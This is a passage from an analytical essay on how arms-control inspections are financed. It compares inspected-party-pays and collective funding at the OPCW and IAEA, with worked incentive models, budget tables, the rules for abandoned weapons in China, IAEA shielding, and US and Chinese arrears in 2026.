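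Syria also had far stronger reasons to conceal weapons. OPCW investigators later held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that still meant to use its weapons would have lost much more from exposure than from any inspection bill, as in the model's case of a secret weapons site.

In both countries, greater openness followed a change of government. The treaty's payment rule stayed the same, but the new leaders had no reason to protect their predecessors' secrets, so they had much less to lose from exposure. Foreign governments also offered them help, which may have contributed. There is no real sign in either case that the fee mattered.

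Albania is closer to the case of the forgotten dump. In 2003, after several years as a member, it declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agents that it had discovered on its territory. It did so even though it was one of the poorest countries in Europe and was liable under the treaty for the cost of inspections. The United States later paid for the destruction, and the Albanian government may have hoped for such help when it declared the stockpile. If so, the case is weaker evidence that fees don't deter declarations, since the prospect of aid can outweigh a fee. States that found old weapons and kept quiet would not appear in the record.

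### Who pays for old and abandoned weapons

The treaty has separate definitions for weapons left over from earlier wars. Old chemical weapons are those made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and now too deteriorated to use. Abandoned chemical weapons are those that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without its consent, and the same shell can be both old and abandoned. The largest case is in China, where the Japanese army left chemical munitions in 1945. China announced in 1992 that there were more than two million.

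A state that abandoned weapons has to pay to destroy them, but it was at first unclear whether it also had to pay for the inspections. Evans (1997), in *Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*, notes that some people read "destruction" to include the cost of verifying it, while others did not. The members did not settle this at their November 1998 conference, so the OPCW's Executive Council had to take it up again.

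They reached agreement on abandoned weapons the following June. Under the OPCW's *Costs of Inspections of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1999), who pays depends on whether the weapons are also old. If they are, the organisation pays for the initial inspection and any others it needs to check the declaration and decide whether regular monitoring is necessary. The abandoning state pays for verification after that. If the weapons are not old, the abandoning state pays for verification from the start.

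The members could not agree on who should pay for inspections of old chemical weapons that a state finds on its own soil. Germany, which had a large interest in the question, argued that the treaty's article on chemical weapons excludes old ones. The rules for old weapons do not mention inspection costs, so in Germany's view the general rule applied and all members should pay. The United States replied that a state must pay to verify the destruction of any weapons it is obliged to destroy, including unusable ones made between 1925 and 1946. Russia also rejected the German reading, and Poland's position was close to the American one. Late in the 1999 conference, Russia proposed treating old weapons like abandoned ones, but other states would not accept this either.

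| Type of weapon | Inspections to check the declaration | Later verification |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned but not old | Abandoning state | Abandoning state |
| Abandoned and old | All members | Abandoning state |
| Old, on the declaring state's own soil (July 1999) | Disputed | Disputed |

Nothing in these exchanges suggests that negotiators considered incentives to declare. In Kelle's account, both sides argued from the wording of the treaty. The preamble to the decision on abandoned weapons lists the inspectorate's tasks and the duties of the states concerned but does not mention encouraging declarations. The governments' positions did match their financial interests. Germany would have saved money if all members paid. The United States and Russia were already paying for inspections of their own stockpiles and would have had to contribute to inspections of German shells as well.

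Even so, the rule for abandoned weapons has sensible effects. The state where the weapons lie never pays for the inspections, and it gains from declaring them because another state then has to remove them. China therefore had good reason to declare what it found. Japan had to pay for the inspections, but it could hardly hide weapons that China was reporting. In the model's terms, the fee fell on a state whose chance of detection was close to one. China's reports were fortunate because Japan could not have produced a full list by itself. Evans explains that Japanese forces burned documents before the surrender, and that the best information came from Chinese discoveries.

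The arrangement can still lead to disputes over quantity. Based on the density of shells in small samples from two pits, Japan estimated that 700,000 abandoned munitions lay in Jilin province, while China's figure was 1.8 million. Japan would benefit from a lower number and China from a higher one, but an honest disagreement is also plausible when most of the shells are still underground.

### When the class of a weapon decides the bill

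A shell made between 1925 and 1946 counts as old only if no one could still use it. The treaty does not define "usable", and when Evans wrote, experts were still debating the criteria. One likely test was whether someone could divert the shell's components to a modern weapon. The state makes the initial judgement in its declaration, and the OPCW then confirms or challenges it.

Usable weapons face the same strict deadlines and intensive verification as a modern arsenal, while the Executive Council may allow more flexibility for unusable ones. A state therefore has good reason to describe its shells as unusable even if inspections are free. The 1999 decision gives an abandoning state a further reason, because all members pay for the initial inspection if it describes the shells that way.

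It also means that nobody knows who will pay for the first visit until the inspectors have assessed the weapons. A state deciding whether to declare a dump has to allow for the inspectors disagreeing with its own assessment. Suppose inspections of unusable shells are free, but there is a one-in-four chance that the inspectors will find the shells usable and charge 4 in total. The expected fee is again 1 and the expected cost of declaring the dump is 3, so the state hides it.

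A generous definition of "unusable" would make this less likely, but the other members would pay more. It might also tempt states to declare usable weapons as unusable. But a state that misdescribes its shells has at least told the inspectors where they are, so the inspectors can correct the description when they arrive. They can't do that if the state hides the shells.

### Charging without discouraging declarations

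A simple remedy, suggested by the 1999 decision, is to make the first inspection of a newly declared site free. The cost to the other members would be modest, at least for old weapons, since only 29 of the 460 inspections up to April 1999 (about 6%) were at old or abandoned weapons sites. Whether it would persuade a state to declare depends on the first visit's share of the total fee. If the $1 million fee for the forgotten dump paid for ten equal visits, a free first visit would reduce the cost of declaring only from $3 million to $2.9 million, and the state would still hide the dump. If the first visit accounted for $600,000, the cost would fall to $2.4 million and the state would declare. A free first inspection is most useful for sites that need a careful initial assessment but little monitoring afterwards, as a pit of rusted shells might.

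Members could go further and waive all fees for low-risk sites. Kaplow and Shavell observe that collecting payments has administrative costs, so it may not be worth having people report and pay for the least harmful acts. Similarly, it may not be worth an inspectorate's time to argue for months over a small invoice for a harmless dump, and the fee may also discourage other states from reporting similar sites.

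Another approach is to charge each state a flat fee, regardless of how many sites it declares. A state that pays $10 million a year whether it declares nine sites or ten has no financial reason to omit the tenth. But this works only if the fee also doesn't depend on whether the state declares any weapons at all. If every possessor state paid a flat $10 million and other states paid nothing, a state with a single small dump would face the entire charge for declaring it. Members would have to base the fee on something the state cannot change by staying silent, such as national income, which would make it very similar to an assessed contribution. A flat fee set high enough to replace the invoices could also discourage states from joining.

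Members could instead make hiding more expensive by charging a state for the cost of detecting what it hid. If detection costs D, the state will declare when

f + k + e < p × (s + D).

Suppose the forgotten dump carries a penalty of 5 and a 0.5 chance of detection. Any detection cost above $1 million would be enough to make the state declare it, even if the state had to pay the inspection fee. For the secret weapons site, the detection cost would have to exceed about $6.7 million, or $3.3 million if inspections were free. The treaty's article on challenge inspections allows the Council to consider charging a state that abuses its right to request one, but has no matching provision for a state that the inspectors catch.

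Such a charge is attractive because it falls only on violators, but it may be hard to collect. A government that has hidden weapons, or a data centre under some future agreement, may refuse to pay, and a poor one may be unable to. Kaplow and Shavell set a maximum fine, which can be the offender's entire wealth. If existing penalties already take everything that members can extract from a state, adding the cost of detection has no effect. The charge would also be harsh on a state that did not know about a weapons dump, unless members reduced it for states that had made a serious effort to search.

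Regulators sometimes reward disclosure directly. *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing* (Friesen, 2000) evaluates a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for firms that audit themselves and report the violations they find. ESMT Berlin, a business school, describes a model by Sun in which the regulator pays firms a subsidy for reporting a hazard. The subsidy shrinks each day, so a firm that delays its report receives less. It reaches zero at the next inspection and then returns to its highest level.

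Treaty members could apply the same idea to inspection fees. For example, a state that declared a newly discovered dump within a month might pay nothing, while one that waited a year would pay in full. Since only the state knows when it found the dump, it could lie about the date to get the discount. Sun's version avoids this problem by counting from the last inspection, a date the inspectorate knows, but it requires inspectors to keep returning to places where the state has declared nothing.

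## Does collective funding produce too many inspections or too few?

More frequent inspections of a state's declared sites bring more assurance, but each visit usually adds less than the one before and costs about the same. Overinspection is inspection beyond the point where the added assurance is worth the inspectorate's expense plus the burden on the host state.

Collective funding seems likely to produce too many inspections. A member that pays only $500 of a $100,000 visit has reason to request any visit worth more than $500 to it, even if the visit is worth far less than $100,000 to all the members together.

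### How many visits each member would want

In a hypothetical year, the first visit is worth about $300,000 to all the members together, and each later visit is worth $1,000 less. A visit costs the inspectorate $100,000 and the host state $40,000. The members should stop at 160 visits, because the next one would be worth no more than its total cost of $140,000.

A member that is not hosting the visit ignores the host's burden and compares its own share of the value with its own share of the fee. If it receives a fraction b of the value and pays a fraction a of the fee, it wants another visit as long as

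b × V > a × $100,000,

where V is the value of that visit to all the members. Under inspected-party-pays, a is zero for every member except the one being inspected.

| | Visits wanted under collective funding | Visits wanted under inspected-party-pays |
|---|---|---|
| Member with 1% of the value and 0.5% of the cost | 250 | 300 |
| Member with equal shares of value and cost | 200 | 300 |
| Member with 15% of the value and 22% of the cost | 153 | 300 |
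| Best number for all members together | 160 | 160 |

The small member wants too many visits under collective funding, as the argument predicts, but it wants even more when the inspected state pays, because it would then support any visit with some value to it, however small. Charging the inspected state therefore strengthens the other members' incentive to overinspect. Only the inspected state has a financial reason to resist, and it will want very few visits because it already knows what is on its own territory. There could be far too many visits or far too few, depending on whether that state can refuse them.

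Under collective funding, the number of inspections depends on which members control the budget. Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear safeguards agreements, members approve a budget and the inspectorate chooses the sites, so no member can order a routine inspection. If small contributors could outvote the others, they might push the number towards 250. But members usually try to agree on budgets by consensus, and then the government that wants the smallest increase has the most influence. In the example, that is the 22% contributor, which would fund slightly fewer inspections than the best number.

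The inspectorate also has its own interests. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials seek larger budgets because their salaries, reputation and influence tend to grow with the budget. The politicians who fund an agency know less than its staff about what the work costs, and they usually approve a whole programme rather than deciding unit by unit. They may accept any programme worth more in total than it costs. In the example, 300 visits are worth about $45 million and cost $42 million, including the burden on hosts, so the members might approve them all, even though every visit after the 160th is worth less than its full cost.

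This is a better argument against collective funding than the one about small shares. A state that pays for its own inspections has a strong reason to learn what they should cost, while a member paying 0.5% of the total budget has almost none. But Niskanen's theory predicts that the budgets of collectively funded inspectorates will grow, and the largest inspectorate's budget has grown very little in real terms.

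### Zero real growth at the IAEA

From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's members held its regular budget to zero real growth, so it could rise only with prices. They eventually agreed to a substantial increase for safeguards, but Shea (2006) recalls in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* that it took years to convince the agency's board.

Shea also describes how the states that pay most of the budget, known as the Geneva Group, control it by informally telling the Director General what they would accept. He takes their views into account when he proposes a figure, so much of the restraint happens before the full membership sees a budget. Governments have other claims on their money, and many do not want an international organisation to gain powers that it might one day use against them. Developing countries also expect more money for technical cooperation, the agency's aid programme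 for peaceful nuclear technology, whenever safeguards receive more. If each extra euro for safeguards comes with 50 cents for aid, a member that pays 22% of both contributes 33 cents instead of 22.

During the years of tight budgets, the safeguards department gave its inspectors computers, added computers to its monitoring systems and persuaded plant operators to submit their declarations electronically. It based more inspectors in regional offices so they could spend more of their time inspecting. It also cut optional inspections, such as those in states with nuclear weapons, and changed its rules, sometimes to get the same assurance by other means and sometimes to require less assurance.

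The policy of zero real growth is still in force. In *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, Findlay (2025) puts the regular safeguards budget for 2024–2025 at €167.7 million a year, or 39% of the agency's regular budget. Between 2019 and 2023 the safeguards budget grew by 12.5% while prices in the euro area rose by 17.6%, so its purchasing power fell by about 4%. Over the same years, the agency had more agreements to apply, more facilities to check and more nuclear material to account for. It also handled 15% more environmental and nuclear samples in 2020–2021 than in the previous two years.

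The agency has responded by leaving safeguards posts vacant. Donors cannot fill the gap because IAEA policy forbids using voluntary contributions for inspectors' salaries, according to a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) study reported by the trade publication WTTL Online. The regular budget therefore limits the number of inspectors even when governments are willing to give more. Voluntary contributions pay for much of the rest, and the agency spent €28.4 million of them on safeguards in 2023. Findlay lists safeguards activities that the 2025 regular budget leaves wholly or partly unfunded, including training, sample analysis and €10.3 million for instruments. These total about €35 million, a fifth of the safeguards budget.

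A real cut in funds during years of rising workload is hard to reconcile with the idea that collective funding makes inspection grow out of control. But these figures do not prove that the IAEA inspects too little. An agency of the kind Niskanen described would also spend its whole budget every year, as the safeguards department does, and publish a long list of unmet needs. Findlay concedes that every organisation has a wish list. Better equipment may also have reduced the number of visits inspectors need to make.

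The poorer members' behaviour is more direct evidence against the argument about small shares. Under a system of relief that began with the 1971 settlement, they paid even less towards safeguards than their normal share of the budget. The relief ended in 2023 for all but the least developed countries, and will end for those in 2031. For decades, an extra inspection cost these members almost nothing, but they did not campaign for more inspections and instead asked for technical cooperation. A government that sees safeguards as mainly a concern of richer states may not want more inspections even if each one costs it only $500.

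### When both payment rules applied at once

In its early years, the OPCW charged states for inspections of weapons sites but not of chemical plants, so the two rules can be compared within one organisation. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) reports how many of each year's planned inspections the OPCW carried out when it was short of money. It gives figures for all inspections and for those of chemical plants, and the weapons-related figures are the difference between the two.

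| | Planned for 2001 | Done in 2001 | Planned for 2002 | Done by June 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry (all members pay) | 132 | 75 (57%) | 132 | 47 (36%) |
| Weapons-related (inspected state reimburses) | 161 | 125 (78%) | 132 | 43 (33%) |
| Total | 293 | 200 (68%) | 264 | 90 (34%) |

In 2001 the OPCW completed a much larger share of the inspections it could charge for than of those it could not. According to its own documents, it cut industry inspections when money was limited. At 75 visits a year, its inspectors would have needed decades to see every declared chemical plant once, so collective funding was not producing too many industry inspections.

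Separating the reasons for missed inspections makes the difference look even larger. The OPCW planned its weapons inspections from the destruction schedules that states submitted, and the US State Department told GAO that these schedules had overstated activity by 30% or more. If the plan for 2001 was 30% too high, there was work for only about 124 weapons-related inspections, and inspectors carried out 125. The 30% figure is an average over several states and may not fit 2001 exactly, but delays at destruction plants could explain nearly all the missed weapons inspections. In that case, almost all the inspections lost to the shortage of money were industry inspections.

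Weapons inspections brought in revenue, but the OPCW had other reasons to put them first. If it missed an inspection at a destruction plant, either the plant would have to stop or the state would destroy weapons unobserved. A later visit could not make up for unobserved destruction, because the evidence would be gone. A visit to a paint factory can wait until the next year. An inspectorate that received no revenue from either kind of inspection would probably have made the same choice.

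Reimbursement was also a poor remedy for a shortage of cash. The OPCW often waited years for payment, so a weapons inspection used up money in the year it took place, much as an industry inspection did. The organisation had frozen hiring from 2000 to 2002, so reimbursement could not add inspectors, and inspectors posted to destruction plants could not inspect chemical works at the same time. The 2001 budget counted on about $3.6 million in reimbursements, but the OPCW invoiced only $2.6 million, which added to the cash shortage.

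By June 2002, the OPCW had completed a slightly larger share of its industry inspections than of its weapons inspections. This may mean only that weapons destruction was again behind schedule. The OPCW needed new money to carry out the remaining industry inspections, and even with it could have done at most 11 a month. GAO could not establish how the cuts had affected the treaty's operation because officials had restricted its access to staff and documents.

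A fairer test would compare inspections of similar urgency that different parties pay for. The 1999 rules for abandoned weapons nearly allow this, as all members pay for the first inspection of old shells and the abandoning state pays for later ones. If the OPCW postponed first inspections more readily than later ones, that would suggest reimbursement itself matters. GAO's figures do not separate these inspections, and there were probably too few to show a pattern. On the existing evidence, reimbursement may have protected weapons inspections a little, but their legal and practical priority is enough to explain the result.

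### How paying states bargain over inspections

A state that pays for its own inspections can try to reduce the number of visits, but treaties often largely fix that number. It can more easily bargain over what a visit involves and how much of it is charged to the state. In their November 1998 decision, *Costs of Verification Under Articles IV and V*, OPCW members took note of papers on "reducing the financial burden of the inspected States Parties where possible".

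For preparation and reporting at a storage or production site, the inspected state pays a fixed charge of ten inspector-days, which covers two inspectors for three days of planning and two of report-writing. If a complicated depot needs six days of planning, the common budget covers the extra three. The state thus has no financial reason to object to thorough preparation, but the inspectorate may have to take the money from something else.

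The state pays an average salary for each inspector who comes. For 1998, the OPCW calculated this average from a model team of seven, made up of a senior team leader, two inspectors one grade below, three more junior inspectors and an assistant. Since the rate is the same whoever comes, a state can lower its bill by asking for fewer inspectors, but not by asking for junior ones. For a four-day visit to a storage depot, cutting the team from seven to five reduces the bill from 38 inspector-days to 30, both including ten for preparation and reporting.

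The decision also allows the OPCW to reduce costs by using monitoring instruments, especially at destruction plants, as long as verification remains effective. The savings could be large because inspectors stay at these plants for as long as the plants operate. If an inspector costs the state $600 a day and a plant runs for 300 days a year, replacing two inspectors with cameras and sensors would save $360,000 a year. Equipment costing $500,000 would then pay for itself in less than a year and a half.

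Whether replacing inspectors with instruments is efficient depends on what the inspectors would have noticed. If the instruments detect the theft of munitions just as reliably, the state saves money and the other members lose no assurance. But the instruments might reduce the chance of detection from 90% to 80%. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone tries to steal munitions, and an undetected theft would cost the other members $10 million, the weaker monitoring costs them an average of $50,000 a year. That is less than the state saves, so the change is still worth accepting. If a theft would cost them $100 million, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, which is more than the state saves. The inspected state has the same financial reason to ask for the instruments in both cases.

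Collectively funded inspectorates also replace people with machines, as the IAEA did. When all members pay, most of those who save money on a cheaper inspection also suffer if it misses something, so they have some reason to weigh the saving against the risk. When the inspected state pays, it gets the saving, while the other members bear the loss of assurance. That state may then ask for cheaper methods that miss too much, and the other members may defend expensive methods that they would have abandoned if they had to pay for them. An inspectorate could guard against both errors by asking, before it agrees to a cheaper method, whether it would have adopted the method if it were spending its own money.

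Some of the IAEA's savings fail this test more clearly than others. Electronic declarations saved inspectors' time without hiding anything from them. Dropping optional inspections in states with nuclear weapons probably did little harm, because those states already have the weapons that safeguards are meant to prevent. A rule that simply requires less checking in other states is harder to defend, unless the inspectorate can show that the old requirement was excessive.

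### Requests made in bad faith

In the cases above, the inspectorate chooses the sites. When members can request inspections themselves, a hostile government can use a request to disrupt a rival's factory, look for commercial or military secrets, or cast suspicion on a state it knows to be innocent. Charging the inspected state would make such requests more attractive, because the rival would also have to pay for the inspection. An agreement that allows inspections on request should therefore not charge the inspected state for them, at least when the inspectors find nothing.

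Charging governments for every inspection they request would deter honest requests as well as dishonest ones. Suppose a challenge inspection costs $500,000 and a government has evidence suggesting a 20% chance of a violation. Exposing the violation would be worth $10 million to all the members together, including $500,000 to the requester. On average, the inspection is worth $2 million to the membership, four times its cost, but only $100,000 to the government that would have to request it. That government won't request the inspection if it has to pay the full cost. It also won't request it if it pays only when inspectors find nothing, because its expected charge would still be $400,000.

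The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by allowing a charge only for abuse, but the charge is a weak deterrent because the Executive Council may well be reluctant to accuse a fellow member of bad faith. If the requester has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the expected charge for the same inspection is $50,000, which would deter few governments that badly wanted to harass a rival.

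The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, gives its council more penalties to use. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it may charge the requester for any preparations and also suspend the requester's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Suspension is probably the better deterrent, since it affects rich and poor states alike. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia used annual quotas instead. New START, for example, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, so a side that used one out of spite had one fewer for a site it really suspected.

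The chemical treaty's record suggests that drafters can worry too much about abuse. In its first quarter-century, no member requested a challenge inspection. Fear of being charged can hardly explain this, because a charge is so unlikely. Governments may have been more afraid of retaliation, or of embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. A new agreement could lower the cost of honest requests by exempting governments from the charge if they submit evidence that the inspectorate considers reasonable, whatever the inspectors find.

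### The dispute over industry inspections

The OPCW has almost returned to a single payment rule because states have destroyed their declared stockpiles. In its budget decision for 2026–2027, the OPCW (2025) expects about €248,000 in reimbursements in 2026, compared with €80 million in assessed contributions. Members are again arguing about chemical industry inspections, and those who complain about the number say it is too low.

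The OPCW used to carry out 241 industry inspections a year but carried out only 200 in 2025. Members approved 210 for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027. India's *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement on the draft budget, had objected to the lower figure, arguing that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections under zero nominal growth. That limit is stricter than the IAEA's because the budget does not rise even with prices. At the members' conference that November, India (2025) also urged the organisation to save money on administration. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supports the return to 241.

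The additional inspections would cost little. The verification budget rises by €963,000 between 2026 and 2027, while the number of industry inspections rises by 31. If the whole increase paid for those inspections, each would cost about €31,000, far less than an average inspection, because the OPCW already pays most of the staff. India pays about 1% of the budget, so each additional inspection would cost it roughly €300. If the overinspection argument is right, a member that pays so little will ask for more inspections. But Britain, which pays about four times as much as India, wanted the same number, and both countries were asking the OPCW to restore an earlier level. The 2027 figures are also preliminary, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists a new draft budget for that year dated 7 October 2026.

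Factors other than money also limit inspections. In March 2026, the OPCW's Director-General warned that the organisation might not complete its industry inspections for the year if conditions did not improve (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). He cited poor security and restrictions in several member states, as well as rising travel costs. At the same meeting, Tuhin, speaking for India, was pleased to note that the inspections were on track (*National Statement of India at the 111th Session*, 2026).

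Members also disagree about where the inspectors should go. The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. Plants that make chemicals on none of the treaty's lists received 130 of them, plants handling chemicals on the second list received 49, and plants handling chemicals on the first and third lists received the other 21. The members are discussing how to assess the risk at second-list plants, how often inspectors should return to them, and how to divide inspections among the types of plant. Tuhin insisted that any change should have the consent of all members and not dilute the existing system. *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), from the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for reform of industry inspections but proposes no numbers.

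Countries have different mixes of plants, so this technical argument about how to divide inspections among plant types also concerns how many inspectors each country receives. The EU made this connection openly when it complained about its share of the 1998 inspections. The treaty limits the burden to some extent by capping one country's annual inspections at third-list and unlisted plants at three plus 5% of the plants it has declared in those two groups, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such plants can receive at most eight a year.

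Since all members pay for these inspections, moving one from India to Germany changes neither country's contribution. The governments are competing only over the burden of hosting, and a government can consistently support a higher total number of inspections while hoping that most take place elsewhere. If the inspected party had to pay, moving an inspection would also move its cost from one country to the other, and the members would presumably find it even harder to agree.

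## Who avoids paying under each rule?

Verification is close to what economists call a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it. If inspectors confirm that a state has destroyed its chemical weapons, all its neighbours are safer, and one neighbour's safety doesn't reduce another's. Some benefits are narrower, such as the easier access to reactor fuel that a state gains by passing its nuclear inspections. But an inspectorate cannot withhold the main benefit, security, from a government that has not paid, so every government is tempted to free-ride by leaving others to pay.

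### Why voluntary funding falls short

Suppose an inspectorate depends on gifts from two states, and each visit costs $100,000. The large state values the first visit at $238,000 and each later visit at $2,000 less than the one before. The small state values each visit at a quarter as much, starting at $59,500.

The large state will pay for 70 visits, since the 71st is worth only $98,000 to it. The small state will pay for none, because even the first is worth less to it than the price. Together they should buy 80, as the 80th is worth $80,000 to the large state and $20,000 to the small one. Voluntary funding therefore produces too few visits, and the large state pays the whole cost although it receives only 80% of the benefit.

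Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser derived this result for military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They found that in 1964 NATO's larger members tended to spend a bigger share of national income on defence. The problem gets worse if no member is large. If four equal states shared the benefits in the example, the first visit would be worth about $74,000 to each, and none would pay for it alone.

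Voluntary contributions to the IAEA fit this pattern fairly well. *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay 2016) lists only ten governments and the European Commission as donors to safeguards. In 2013 the United States gave €22.2 million on top of its regular contribution of €35.7 million, and together these made up about a third of all safeguards funding. For 2016 the agency had €7.6 million in voluntary contributions but still lacked €13.5 million for planned safeguards work.

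But the donors also include Finland and Norway, which, under the theory, should leave the funding to the United States. Donors often earmark their gifts, so they may be paying partly for a say in what the agency does. According to Findlay, the agency can offer only one-year contracts for posts that depend on gifts, and it has lost many leading experts as a result.

### What a legal share settles

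Assessed contributions replace voluntary gifts with a legal duty to pay. If the large state in the example must pay 80% of the cost of every visit and the small state 20%, both will want 80 visits, because each state's share of the cost equals its share of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended that allies divide the cost of additional defence this way.

| | Voluntary funding | Assessed shares of 80% and 20% |
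|---|---|---|
| Visits | 70 | 80 |
| Large state pays | $7.0 million | $6.4 million |
| Small state pays | $0 | $1.6 million |
| Large state's gain after paying | $4.8 million | $6.3 million |
| Small state's gain after paying | $3.0 million | $1.6 million |

The small state still gains from the agreement, but less than it did when the large state paid for everything. It will therefore prefer voluntary funding unless the large state refuses to join on those terms. This is a good reason to settle each state's share of the cost in the treaty, before any inspections begin.

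Setting each member's share by law doesn't settle how large the budget should be. If each state had to pay half, the large state would want 95 visits and the small state only 20. In practice, shares mostly follow national income, which may differ a lot from what each state gains from verification, so members will usually disagree about the total.

A legal duty does not ensure that members pay either. According to Findlay, the IAEA collected 92.8% of its compulsory contributions in 2013, while the fund for its aid projects, which suggests a share for each member but does not require payment, received between 89% and 96% of its target each year over a decade. At least 50 of the 162 members gave the fund nothing in 2014, so it evidently relied on the larger donors. A published share and some pressure from other governments may achieve much of what a legal duty does, at least when the main donors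 have accepted the target.

### Shielding poorer members at the IAEA

IAEA members deliberately allowed some free-riding. Under an arrangement called shielding, which began in 1971, richer members paid part of poorer members' share of safeguards costs. Findlay reports that by 2014, 116 members were receiving this relief and 32 were paying extra to make up the difference. The other 14 paid their normal share.

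In September 2000, members voted to end the system. The resolution, the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (2000), divided the shielded states into four groups by how their income per head compared with the average in the fifteen richest members. From 2004, each group's contributions would rise every year until the relief was gone.

| Shielded states | Years until the relief ends |
|---|---|
| Income per head above 20% of the average | 7 |
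| Income per head from 11% to 20% of the average | 12 |
| Income per head below 11%, but not among the least developed countries | 17 |
| Least developed countries | 25 |

The process has taken longer than the resolution intended, and the least developed countries still receive relief.

Findlay objected that much of the benefit went to countries that did not need it. In 2015 shielding saved poorer members €6.1 million, of which €4.3 million went to ten countries, including China, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. China alone saved nearly €1.8 million. The remaining hundred or so shielded states saved an average of about €17,000 each. The United States paid an extra €2 million.

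The frozen list also produced anomalies. Greece lost its relief in 2012 and could not get it back, although its economy had collapsed. Saudi Arabia kept its relief despite a much higher income per head. Congo and Papua New Guinea joined too late to get relief and paid the normal rate, although they were poorer than most of the states on the list. Findlay wanted to end the system at once for all but the least developed countries. He also urged China to give up its relief voluntarily, which the resolution allowed any state to do.

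The best argument for shielding poorer members is that members should pay according to their means. A sum that a rich government would hardly notice can matter to a poor one with few doctors or teachers. The poorer government would probably also be willing to pay less for extra assurance about reactors abroad, so a lower charge may be closer to what safeguards are worth to it. Shielding also helped win poorer members' consent to a much larger safeguards budget in 1971.

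This defence justifies shielding the poorest states, but not the list as it stood in 2015. The UN scale already reduces poor states' shares, so shielding gave them a second discount. Income per head is also a poor guide to what a government can afford. China, for example, had the world's second-largest economy and could easily have paid €1.8 million. Findlay's exception for the least developed countries would have kept most of the worthwhile protection at little cost to the other states.

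### When the largest members pay late

Shielding never reduced the IAEA's income, because richer members paid the difference. Findlay considers late payment a bigger financial problem. In September 2015 the United States owed the agency €55.4 million and $11 million, about ten times what shielding saved all the poorer members combined that year.

IAEA contributions are due on 1 January, but the United States normally pays in October at the earliest, when its next fiscal year begins. Congress introduced this delay in 1981, at the Reagan administration's urging, to make a one-time saving in the federal budget. To return to the original timetable, the United States would have to pay twice in one year.

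By 2026 China was also paying late. The former Australian officials John Carlson and John Tilemann put the two countries' combined share at 45% of the budget, or roughly $250 million, in a September column for The Korea Times, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. In June, Director General Rafael Grossi had warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

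The timing of his warning makes sense. If every other member paid in full on 1 January, 55% of the budget would last until about 20 July. The agency also has a working capital fund to cover late payments, but when Findlay wrote, it held only two weeks' spending, enough to keep the agency going until early August. The agency would need about ten weeks' spending in reserve to last until October.

The OPCW faced even more serious trouble that autumn. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because of US arrears. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that about €20 million was missing and that she had asked all divisions to pause their operational activities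 from 1 December. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that planned operations would have to stop from 1 January unless the arrears arrived very soon.

The pause could affect Syria, where inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since Bashar al-Assad fell. *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Times of Israel, 2026) quotes Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, as saying that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. If it paid nothing more before the speech, it still owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the missing sum, so other members must also have been behind.

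Arrears on this scale were new for the United States at the OPCW. The OPCW's *Monthly Financial Situation Report as at 31 January 2024* (2024) shows no American debt from earlier years. Such debts totalled €7.1 million across all members, and Venezuela, Argentina and China owed more than half.

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts that large members will pay too much, so it does not easily explain why the two largest contributors pay late. Part of the reason may be that the inspectorate's reserves and other members' money keep inspections going, so a late payer gets the same security and keeps its cash for longer. A state with a tiny share could do the same, but it would save almost nothing. A large contributor can also use its unpaid dues to bargain over how the organisation is run.

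The American government seems to see some value in verification. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department credits two leading nonproliferation agencies with directly advancing US security.

Other members have been slow to fill the gaps, as the two-state example suggests. In TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, Grossi says he has not seen any of the UN's ten largest contributors offer to cover what the United States withholds. Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) reports that Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November 2026, but both countries earmarked the money for particular purposes. Even without that restriction, the gifts would have covered less than a tenth of the gap.

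### Why inspection invoices brought in too little

Charging the inspected states does not guarantee income either. From 1997 to mid-2002, the OPCW budgeted for $26.1 million in reimbursements, invoiced $15.5 million and collected $13.5 million, according to GAO.

| Millions of 2001 dollars | Budgeted | Invoiced | Collected | Still owed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
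| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 2001 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 2002 (invoices to February, payments to June) | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Leaving out 2002 is fairer because the figures for that year compare a full year's budget with two months of invoices. By the end of 2001, the OPCW had budgeted for $23.5 million and collected $12.1 million, a shortfall of $11.4 million. It had never invoiced most of the missing money.

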